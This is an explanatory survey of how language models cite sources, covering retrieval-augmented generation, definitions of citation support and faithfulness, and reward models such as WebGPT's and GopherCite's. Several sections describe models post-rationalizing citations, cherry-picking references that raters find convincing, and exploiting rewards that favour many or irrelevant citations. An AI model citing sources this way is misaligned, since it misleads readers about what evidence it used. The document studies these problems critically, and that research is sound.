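# Citation-grounded answers from language models: rewards for good sources and the problem of citation faithfulness

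## What a citation in a model's answer can and cannot show

Language models produce fluent text whether or not the facts in it are right. Developers of chatbots and search assistants therefore often let a model search the web or a collection of documents and have it cite sources so that readers can check the answer. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer.

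Models learn to cite partly through training that rewards some answers over others. Different rewards may favour answers that people prefer, answers that cite sources rated as high quality, or answers whose cited passages support the claims. A model can score well on any of these rewards even if the citations played no part in producing its answer.

### One question, from search to answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for Claude's search feature, includes an example in which a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", and the search system returns a Wikipedia article. The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites the article with its address and a short quotation. The quotation gives the years of Shannon's life but ends before any mention of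 Petoskey, so a reader has to open the page to check the birthplace. Anthropic also says that the model searches for recent or changing information but normally answers directly when asked about established facts. Shannon's birth date is an established fact, and a large model could probably have supplied it without the search.

A typical retrieval system splits its documents into short passages, scores each against the query and gives the model the few that rank highest, in a numbered list. As it writes, the model inserts markers, usually bracketed numbers, that point to passages in the list. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Passage 2 identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and passage 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004, so a complete citation needs both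 numbers. If a model gives the right date but cites passage 3 instead of passage 2, Buchmann and Gurevych call the error citation failure. If it answers "1960", which no combination of the passages supports, they call the error response failure, and changing the citations cannot fix it.

Citation formats differ in how much they help the reader. Google's search feature for its Gemini models marks a stretch of the answer by its first and last characters and links it to a web address. In Google's example about the 2024 European football championship, the sentence on Spain's win links to Al Jazeera and the next sentence links to the website of UEFA, the sport's European governing body. Google's sample program labels the answer's own sentence "Cited text", whereas Anthropic uses that label for words from the source. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys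 134 papers on generating text with evidence. It finds that 43% of them cite whole documents, which leaves most of the checking to the reader, while 40% cite paragraphs and only 12% cite single sentences.

### Three ways of adding citations

A model can cite sources as it writes, which *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls generation-time citation. The model produces text and citation markers together, left to right, and chooses each marker based on the retrieved evidence and the text so far. This is simple and fast because it takes a single pass. However, the marker usually comes after the claim it is attached to, so the model has already made the claim when it chooses a source.

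Another method reverses that order and picks the evidence before writing. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model first copies out the spans of source text it will need and sorts them into ordered clusters, one for each planned sentence. It then writes each sentence from its cluster and the sentences before it. That cluster, often only a phrase or two long, serves as the sentence's citation. Each answer takes several calls to the model. This method ties citation to writing more closely than adding a marker at the end of a sentence does, but the model can still use information outside the cluster. In the version that relies on prompting alone, it sees much of the surrounding documents with the chosen spans highlighted, and it always has the facts that training stored in its weights.

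A system can also write its answer first and search for sources afterwards, which Saxena and colleagues call post-hoc citation. A second pass looks for passages that fit each claim and adds or corrects citations, with the advantage of seeing the whole draft at once. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) regard these citations as unfaithful by design, because the matching starts only after the answer exists. They include systems where the model read retrieved passages before writing but a separate, later search supplies the citations, since those citations do not record what the first passages contributed. They make a weaker claim about citations added during writing, which may reflect how the model reached its answer but are not guaranteed to.

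It is easy to confuse when a model searches with when it adds citations. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, "post-retrieval" methods search before writing, but the name doesn't specify when the citation markers are added.

### Five properties that come apart

A citation can suggest that the source exists, that it is reliable, that it supports the claim, that the model used it, and that the claim is true. Any of these can fail on its own, with one partial exception. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The evidence is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968).

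Suppose the model states the age correctly but cites a Harrison biography that nobody ever wrote. The claim is still true, but a book that doesn't exist cannot be reliable, support the claim or influence the answer. Wallat and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search system, often invented titles and authors, and that readers can spot such inventions fairly easily. Good engineering can prevent them. In *Citations*, the documentation for a feature that cites files supplied by the user, Anthropic states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantees only that the cited location exists in the file. The documentation's sample file is labelled "This is a trustworthy document", but that is the judgement of whoever uploaded it.

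Only reliability fails when the model takes both dates from an anonymous fan forum post that happens to be right. The post exists, it contains enough to work out the age, the model relied on it, and the age is correct, but a careful reader would still want a better source.

Support can fail even when everything else is in order. Suppose the model cites a reputable page that gives Harrison's birth date but doesn't mention the album. The model took the birth date from the page and the release date from memory, so the page does not establish the claim.

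A cited source can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to produce the claim. For example, a model might produce a person's age, 25, entirely from memory and then cite an encyclopedia paragraph that confirms it. A claim can also be false even when the model used the cited source correctly. If a normally dependable encyclopedia misprints the person's birth year as 1944, the model might read the entry, subtract correctly, write the wrong age, 24, and cite the page.

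### Support, and the "according to" test

Support has the most developed definition of the five. Rashkin and colleagues called their standard "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. The system must supply a statement *s* along with some parts *P* of a body of documents. The statement is attributable to *P* at a time *t* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*. The time matters for a statement such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which is false in 2010 and true in 2021.

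Statements in conversation often need rewriting before the test can apply. "He was 25 years old" has no definite meaning alone, so Rashkin and colleagues test a full version that names Harrison and the album. They also allow some reasoning between passage and claim. A passage that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films can support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, provided the hearer can add and knows that these films make up the trilogy. How much background knowledge to assume is a judgement call. The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" also leaves the strictness to whoever applies the standard, so automatic support checkers are imprecise about what counts as support too.

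Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude source quality and factual truth from their standard. They take the source as given and expect others to measure its quality separately. They also don't test how the system arrived at the statement.

### The right citation for the wrong reason

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the gap with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The search returns two documents. Document 1 contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 contains "Berlin has the best night-life". The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1.

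The model could have produced that answer in two ways. It could have taken the name from document 1, or it could have produced "Berlin" from memory and then searched the documents for something that agreed. The text and the result of the "according to" test are the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization, in which the model makes a claim first, often from memory, and then finds a passage that seems to fit. This process can also produce a visibly wrong citation, as when the model cites document 2 merely because it contains the word "Berlin". *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the passage does support the claim. The broader sense is more useful because the process is the same whether or not the passage supports the claim.

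From this case Wallat and colleagues build a definition in three parts. Let *s* be a statement in the answer and *A* the set of documents that the system retrieved. A citation of document *a* for *s* is faithful if:

- *a* belongs to *A*;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal impact on *s*.

The first condition excludes invented sources. The second requires the source to support the claim, as before, and the third requires the model to have used the source in producing its answer. None of them requires the source to be reliable or the claim to be true, so a citation of an unreliable website can still be fully faithful.

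The third condition is the hard one, and Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract. Every document in the input has some small effect on the model's computation, and the definition sets no threshold for how large that effect must be. Another difficulty, familiar from philosophical work on causation, is that a model that took "Berlin" from document 1 might have answered "Berlin" without it. Getting the same answer after removing a document therefore does not prove that the model hadn't used it. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in one of their necessary conditions, which says that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, either the statement or the process behind it should change. For instance, the model may answer from memory instead. Another of their necessary conditions, which they used as the basis for an experiment, is that adding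 irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

Researchers disagree about what evidence could settle whether a citation is faithful. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue that a model's inputs and outputs cannot reveal faithfulness and that one has to examine its internal computation. Abbas and colleagues instead edit a fact in the passages, ask again, and check whether the model follows the edit or repeats the original. Van Dort and Heuss are right about a single answer, since the two Berlin answers are word for word the same, but their claim is too strong if it covers all behaviour. If a model keeps giving the old date after every passage has changed, that is evidence about where the date came from, at least in the edited version of the task.

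A passage can support a claim even if the model did not use it to produce the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych would have a model cite the relevant documents even when it already has the information in memory, because the purpose of a citation is to let readers verify the answer. This argument is strong for readers who open the source and understand it, but weaker for those who cannot. Van Dort and Heuss imagine a medical system that gets a drug interaction from memory and attaches a document that happens to agree. A patient who sees the citation may conclude that the system consulted the document, and may expect it to follow the document when the medical advice changes. Post-rationalization, where the model adds a source to an answer it already has, gives the patient no reason to expect this. Abbas and colleagues add that agreement is easy to get when the model selects a passage because it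 agrees. The passage may still be good evidence, but the citation doesn't show whether the model left out passages that disagreed.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

The literature uses "faithfulness" to mean either that a source supports an answer or that the model used the source to produce it. In work on summarization, a faithful summary is one that the source document supports, and some papers on RAG use "answer faithfulness" in the same sense. In research on explaining models, a faithful explanation is one that reflects how the model reached its output. A high "faithfulness" score may therefore not show whether the model used its sources. "Attribution" is similarly ambiguous. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support an output,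 from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that influenced it. They were mainly concerned with influence from training data, but the distinction also applies to passages in the input.

From here on, a cited passage "supports" a claim if it contains enough to establish the claim. Many papers call this citation correctness. "Citation faithfulness" also requires that the model relied on the passage when writing the claim.

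### How a reward changes what a model writes

A reward model scores answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe in three steps: train a language model to follow questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective, and optimizing it too hard can produce answers that score well but serve people badly. A reward model that reads only the question, the passages and the cited answer cannot distinguish the two Berlin answers and must give them the same score, because its input is identical both times.

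The policy is the language model under training. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the situation is the question, the retrieved passages and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model runs its own searches, the policy also writes the queries. The policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training adjusts its weights so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

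Best-of-n uses a reward model without training the policy at all. For a question $x$, the system samples $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \, r(x, y_i)$$

*RewardBench 2* (2025) points out that this method leaves the answering model's weights unchanged and improves answers through extra computation at the time of answering. Sampling more answers (a larger $n$) makes it more likely that one of them is very good, but also that one of them exploits a mistake in the reward model, a risk that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) stresses. If a reward model slightly overrates answers with many citation markers, the best of 4 samples may look normal while the best of 400 is full of them.

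Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does change the policy. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

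Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on training a web-search agent, explains that GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. If one answer out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and theirs about −0.58. If the rewards are 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the advantages are the same. A difference of 0.02, which may be only scoring noise, therefore affects the policy as strongly as the difference between success and failure. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for updating the policy. *OR Else* (2026)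 notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When the reward is one number for the whole answer, every token receives the same advantage, so a citation marker that points to the wrong passage gains probability along with the rest of a well-scored answer.

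## Reward models trained on human comparisons of cited answers

People can usually pick the better of two cited answers, but it is hard to write a rule for doing so. The earliest systems that trained language models to cite with human feedback therefore built their reward models from people's choices. OpenAI's WebGPT in 2021 and DeepMind's GopherCite in 2022 established this method.

### How WebGPT gathered its references

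In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary of the question, the quotes it has collected, its past actions, the part of the page on view and the number of actions left. It replies with one command, which can be to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The summary is the model's only memory of earlier steps.

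The model collects references with the quote command. If the quoted text appears on the current page, the program stores it with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ends when the model stops or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotes. The model then receives the question and the stored quotes, without the rest of the pages, and writes its answer.

One example question asks how to train crows to bring gifts. In the log, the model runs a search, clicks on a birdwatching blog and stores a quote of its claim that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans. Nakano and colleagues relied on human raters to judge whether the blog is a good authority for this.

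GPT-3 could not operate the browser without training, so contractors first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of themselves using it to answer questions. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Training on these demonstrations taught the model to imitate the contractors. To improve the model beyond imitation, Nakano and colleagues then had contractors compare its answers.

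### Seven steps, one label

They collected about 21,500 comparisons between two answers to the same question, trained reward models on about 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. A comparison took about ten minutes and had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not have an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any references that the answer relies on.
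4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and give a final rating for overall usefulness.

WebGPT's instructions to contractors ranked unsupported information as the first consideration, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question. Citation errors ranked fourth, together with coherence. Contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim, but did not have to research whether the claim was true. "Supported" in WebGPT therefore combines support with source quality.

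The reward model was trained only on the final rating, with "much better" and "better" counted as the same. For most of the project, everything except the final rating was optional in 90% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues also tried having the reward model predict some of the other judgements, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

A contractor could mark an answer down for relying on a bad website, but the label would record only a preference for the other answer. The reward model had to learn from thousands of such labels whether the problem was the website, the claims or the prose. Some later systems score source quality separately.

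### From comparisons to scores

The reward model reads a question and an answer with its references, and returns a number. If answers $A$ and $B$ score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $A$ is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking things from paired comparisons.

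Suppose the reward model gives $A$ a score of 1.4 and $B$ a score of 0.6. The difference of 0.8 means the model predicts that a rater will choose $A$ with probability 0.69. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chooses $A$, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chooses $B$, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient more than twice as large. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer.

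The formula depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a question changes no prediction, so a single score means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same question. The labels are also noisy. Two contractors agreed in 73% of comparisons, which is about how often the formula predicts that people will prefer an answer that scores one point higher.

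### Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning

The strongest version of WebGPT had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-n with 64 answers to each question. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

The higher figure, 69%, does not measure citation quality. Nakano and colleagues removed all citations and references before the comparison with Reddit, since Reddit answers rarely have any, and gave new contractors much shorter instructions. The 56% comes from the same detailed procedure that produced the training data, with references visible. It shows that the system got better at satisfying the preferences the reward model had learned to predict, including which references contractors like.

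Selecting the best of 64 sampled answers worked better than reinforcement learning, though both methods used the same reward model. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest several explanations. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and evaluate what it found with hindsight. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from the demonstration-only model and from best-of-n selection, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit than for reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 requires 64 browsing sessions for every question.

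### Exact quotes in GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model. GopherCite passes the user's question directly to Google Search and reads long stretches of the returned pages instead of browsing. It then writes a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document, separated by special markers.

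The markers let a program control what the model may write in each part of its answer. The model can use any token in the claim. In the title, the program allows only tokens that spell out the title of a document in the input. In the quotation, it allows only tokens that begin or continue an unbroken stretch of text from those documents, so the model cannot misquote. Without this constraint, the model copied quotes exactly about 75% of the time after its first round of fine-tuning.

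Since the claim comes before the quotation, the probability of the pair splits into two factors:

$$p(\text{claim}, \text{quote} \mid \text{question}) = p(\text{claim} \mid \text{question}) \; p(\text{quote} \mid \text{claim}, \text{question})$$

In the second factor, the model chooses a quotation to fit a claim it has already written. This is the same order as in post-rationalization, although the claim may still come from the documents in the input. Menick and colleagues say they do not try to guarantee that the evidence reflects why the model made the claim. They wanted evidence that people could check quickly.

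### Plausible, supported, preferred

GopherCite's raters saw two answers to a question, each with a quotation, and judged whether each answer was "plausible" and whether it was "supported". An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It is supported if the quotation by itself is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. The raters then picked the answer they preferred. If only one answer was both plausible and supported, the instructions told them to prefer it. Otherwise they could favour helpful answers, natural English or evidence that took less time to read.

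Raters saw the document's title but not its web address, and were instructed to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. The labels therefore contain very little information about source quality. They also contain a little information about truth, because raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false.

The reward model trained on 33,242 pairs. Most came from raters, but Menick and colleagues built about 5,800 from FEVER, a dataset of claims that people have checked against Wikipedia. Some of the FEVER pairs contain the same answer twice, once with its proper quotation and once with random sentences, so only the evidence differs, which is seldom true of pairs that raters compare.

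Besides predicting which answer raters preferred, GopherCite's reward model predicted whether each answer was both supported and plausible. The loss for this extra prediction is called an auxiliary loss, and training minimized the average of the two losses. This gave the model a direct signal about support, which WebGPT's reward model lacked, although a single yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a rejected answer was unsupported, implausible or both.

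Menick and colleagues measured the share of answers that raters judged both plausible and supported. The questions came from ELI5 and from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions that people typed into Google Search.

| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
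| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 75% | 67% |

Most of the gain again comes from selection. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, with error margins of six to eight points, so the gap between 80% and 75% on Natural Questions may be due to chance.

GopherCite could also use the reward model to decline questions, replying "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a fixed threshold. When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, the share of good answers rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. The reward score was better for deciding which questions to decline than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

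One threshold worked for every question, which is a little surprising because comparisons determine only the differences in score between answers to the same question. The auxiliary loss may have helped, because "supported and plausible" is a judgement about a single answer.

### Convincing evidence for false answers

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. Raters judged 59% of its answers both plausible and supported. Only 22% were both truthful and informative, about the same as the 21% for the original Gopher, which gave no quotations.

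When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. These errors are partly due to the quotation requirement. To support a true answer about Red Bull, the model needs a page saying that the drink does not make people grow wings, and people rarely write such pages. In their public summary of GopherCite, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) propose that future models ask whether the user wants the literal truth or the truth inside an advertisement. That would fix the Red Bull answer, but it would not help when a page's author is sincerely wrong.

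WebGPT did better on the same benchmark. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, ahead of GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering of results and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources. Even so, WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". WebGPT and GopherCite had different base models and search methods, and the two teams scored the answers differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether WebGPT did better because of its trustworthiness ratings, which GopherCite's raters never made.

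Both teams worried more about a problem that their labels could not reveal, because a rater sees only the references that the model chose to show. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing to anyone who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. The study exists, supports the claim and may come from a respectable journal, so a rater could judge it favourably at every one of WebGPT's seven steps. Nakano and colleagues therefore warn that their procedure rewards models that "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing".

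Nakano and colleagues saw what they took to be early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. To test this tendency, they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. One affirming question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" WebGPT tended to give inaccurate answers more often to affirming questions, though the researchers say that 60 questions are too few for a firm conclusion. The test measured accuracy rather than the choice of references, so it is only indirect evidence of cherry-picking.

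Both teams suggest debate as a possible remedy. One model would look for evidence against what another has argued, so the rater might learn about the failed replications.

### A model in the rater's place

Ten minutes of an educated contractor's time is expensive, and a language model can compare thousands of answers in an afternoon. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, replaced the human labels altogether. They took questions with web references, restaurant data and news articles from three existing datasets, and for each item had two models out of a pool of twelve write a response. OpenAI's o3-mini then compared the two responses on four criteria:

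- **Hallucination**: the response should contain only what the supplied material supports, even if the model remembers something different.
- **Comprehensiveness**: it should use all the relevant material.
- **Verbosity**: it should be concise.
- **Attribution**: it should refer explicitly to the passages, so that readers can trace the information.

o3-mini judged each criterion separately and then gave an overall preference, with instructions to give the first two more weight. This produced 35,000 training pairs. Attribution was one of the two criteria with less weight and applied only to the 11,000 web questions, so most of this reward has little to do with citations. None of the criteria covers whether the sources are reliable.

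Human annotators agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report that o3-mini confirmed 97% of its judgements on a second look, but this test is easy to pass because they showed it the earlier judgement and asked whether it still agreed. Their reward model, trained on the 35,000 pairs, picked the preferred response in 84% of test cases, while the best of ten existing reward models reached 76%. Since o3-mini also labelled the test cases, these figures measure how well each model predicts o3-mini's judgements, and only the new model had been trained on them.

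The policy did improve by human standards. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on responses chosen by best-of-16 selection, o3-mini preferred its new responses to its old ones 68% of the time and human annotators did so 66% of the time. On the web questions, the only ones with an attribution criterion, human annotators preferred the new responses 62% of the time, in a sample of just 50.

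### Whether people prefer more citations

All of these rewards assume that the people or models making the comparisons respond to citations for good reasons. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, tested this on ordinary users. On their website, anyone can ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models that search the web, and vote for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks and analysed them with an extended Bradley–Terry model. It can be written as:

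$$r_A - r_B = (s_A - s_B) + \sum_k \beta_k \, \Delta x_k$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $\Delta x_k$ is the difference between the answers in feature $k$, on a normalized scale, and $\beta_k$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that is one unit higher on the citation scale has about a 55% chance of winning.

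Miroyan and colleagues tested whether people prefer answers with more citations because the evidence is better. They had a language model split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims, read the cited pages and label each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. In these votes, irrelevant citations counted almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

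Miroyan and colleagues note that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.334, and they have room for more citations. The labels may also contain errors. If the language model marked some supporting citations as irrelevant, that would pull the two coefficients closer together.

However, an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same thing. Participants saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but Ding and colleagues only recorded who checked, so some may already have been suspicious.

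Search Arena users also preferred some types of source to others. With the number of citations held constant, answers won slightly more often when they cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, community platforms such as Substack or social media such as TikTok, and slightly less often when they cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too out of date for current events. Those are fair reasons to dislike a particular citation, but they make the votes a poor guide to which sources are reliable.

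Expert raters, by contrast, preferred answers that cited a more diverse range of sources but had fewer citations overall. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) report this in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, both for 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers and for 169 by annotators with doctoral-level training. All the raters had access to the cited sources. In the larger set the effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

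This conflicts with Search Arena less than it seems. Hou and colleagues measure diversity by entropy, so four citations of four different sources score 2 and four citations of the same source score 0. With diversity held constant, many of the extra citations will be repeats of sources already cited. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, and a reader could easily like an answer with six sources but dislike one that cites the same source six times.

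In the smaller set, experts also penalized answers whose citation numbers did not match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation. This is sensible, but a reader can spot a mismatch without opening any of the sources. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether experts penalize citations that fail to support their claims, so there are no expert figures to compare with the 0.29 and 0.27.

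### What the reward model learns from such votes

Miroyan and colleagues fitted the votes with the same formula that reward models train on, so although they did not train a reward model, their coefficients give a fair idea of what one would learn from the same data. One more unit of either supporting or irrelevant citations would raise an answer's predicted chance of beating an equal rival to about 57%. Supporting citations are harder to produce, because the policy has to find a passage that establishes the claim, whereas it can add irrelevant ones by citing whatever is at hand. Training against this reward would give the policy almost no reason to look for supporting passages, and ways of exploiting such a reward have been a steady concern since.

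The reward model would be predicting the votes correctly, so more votes of the same kind would only teach it the same preference more precisely.

It is less clear how much of this applies to WebGPT and GopherCite. Whereas Search Arena's voters chose their own criteria, WebGPT's and GopherCite's raters had instructions to look for support and saw the quoted passages, which the reward models also received as input. A reward model given only the answer and its citation markers has an even harder task, because nothing in its input distinguishes a supporting citation from an irrelevant one.

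Replacing the voters with a language model changes the bias but doesn't remove it. Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same pairs as the experts, without access to the sources. All four tended to favour diverse citations, but none showed the experts' strong dislike of mismatched reference lists. Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists but not the answers. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Wrong years in the recent or distant past had a larger effect than future years, which are impossible. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points, even though this change would most trouble a reader who clicks on the links.

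Models and people may also differ on which sentences need a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) examined sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed". All but the smallest of the models it compared picked these sentences more often than people did, in two cases by more than 25%, perhaps because their training data contained so many of these tags. A reward based on these models' choices could encourage citations where readers don't want them.

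### The case for references

Nakano and colleagues defended the use of references despite knowing about cherry-picking. They argued that claims without references are harder to judge, because a rater has to research each one, and it may be technical, vague or a matter of opinion. Judging whether a set of passages supports a claim is much easier, and it is easier to write clear instructions for. Raters should therefore agree more often, and each comparison should be more useful for training the reward model. Readers can also follow up the sources.

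This is a good argument, though Nakano and colleagues did not test its central claim. They report 73% agreement between contractors who had references, but no figure for contractors who lacked them. In Search Arena, experts agreed with the original users on 68% of non-tied votes, but this is only a loose comparison because those users asked their own questions and judged by their own tastes. The argument also concerns how easily raters can judge support, and GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show how much support can differ from truth.

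The argument works only if raters read the passages. WebGPT's procedure took ten minutes per comparison largely because it made contractors read them, at least some of the time. The votes in Search Arena suggest what people reward when nobody asks them to read the sources. Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters explicit instructions about citations and tools that show the key passage from each source, and giving model judges access to the sources as well. This would help raters spot irrelevant citations, but not cherry-picking, because the model has left out the passages that would change their minds.

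## How a judgement of source quality enters the reward

WebGPT's preference labels mixed source quality with everything else that contractors liked or disliked about an answer. Developers can instead judge source quality separately, in four places. The search system can rank or remove pages before the model reads them. Raters, or a judge model in their place, can look at the name of each cited site. The developer can attach a reliability score to every document. The reward can include points for well-rated sources. Only the last method makes source quality a term in the reward. The others affect training indirectly, through the pages that the model can cite or the answers that a judge prefers.

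### What the search system returns

A model can only cite pages it finds. On the open web, the company that runs the search engine decides which pages to return, and WebGPT depended on Bing for this first selection. Search companies use many signals to choose pages. One of the oldest is PageRank, Google's original ranking algorithm, which gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it. PageRank measures a page's standing among people who make websites but doesn't check the page's claims.

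In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the model do part of the source selection. The prompt for their search agent, WebFilter, names wikipedia.org and gov.cn, the Chinese government's domain, as trusted. It also explains search operators such as "site:", which restricts a search to one website. One of the agents they compared it with, a version of Search-R1, searches only Wikipedia, so its developers settled the question of source quality when they chose the collection.

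### Judges who see the site's name

*DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating long research reports, lists each cited domain once and has a judge model rate it from 1 to 10 on its institutional backing, past reliability and editorial standards. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, and established news organisations 7 or 8. The report's score is the average of its domains' ratings, so a report that cites a government site once and a weak blog twenty times scores the same as one that cites each of them once.

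*SourceBench* (2026) assesses the cited page in more detail, including whether the author has verifiable credentials and whether the site discloses its owners. However, it automatically gives any .gov or .edu address the top score for authority, so a student's personal page on a university server would get it too.

These methods assume that models can identify authoritative sites. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this by having five open models rate web domains from a set of 10,000 and comparing the ratings with PageRank scores from 0 to 9. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, achieved the best rank correlation, 0.75, when shown only the domain names, two at a time. A correlation of 1 would mean exactly the same order.

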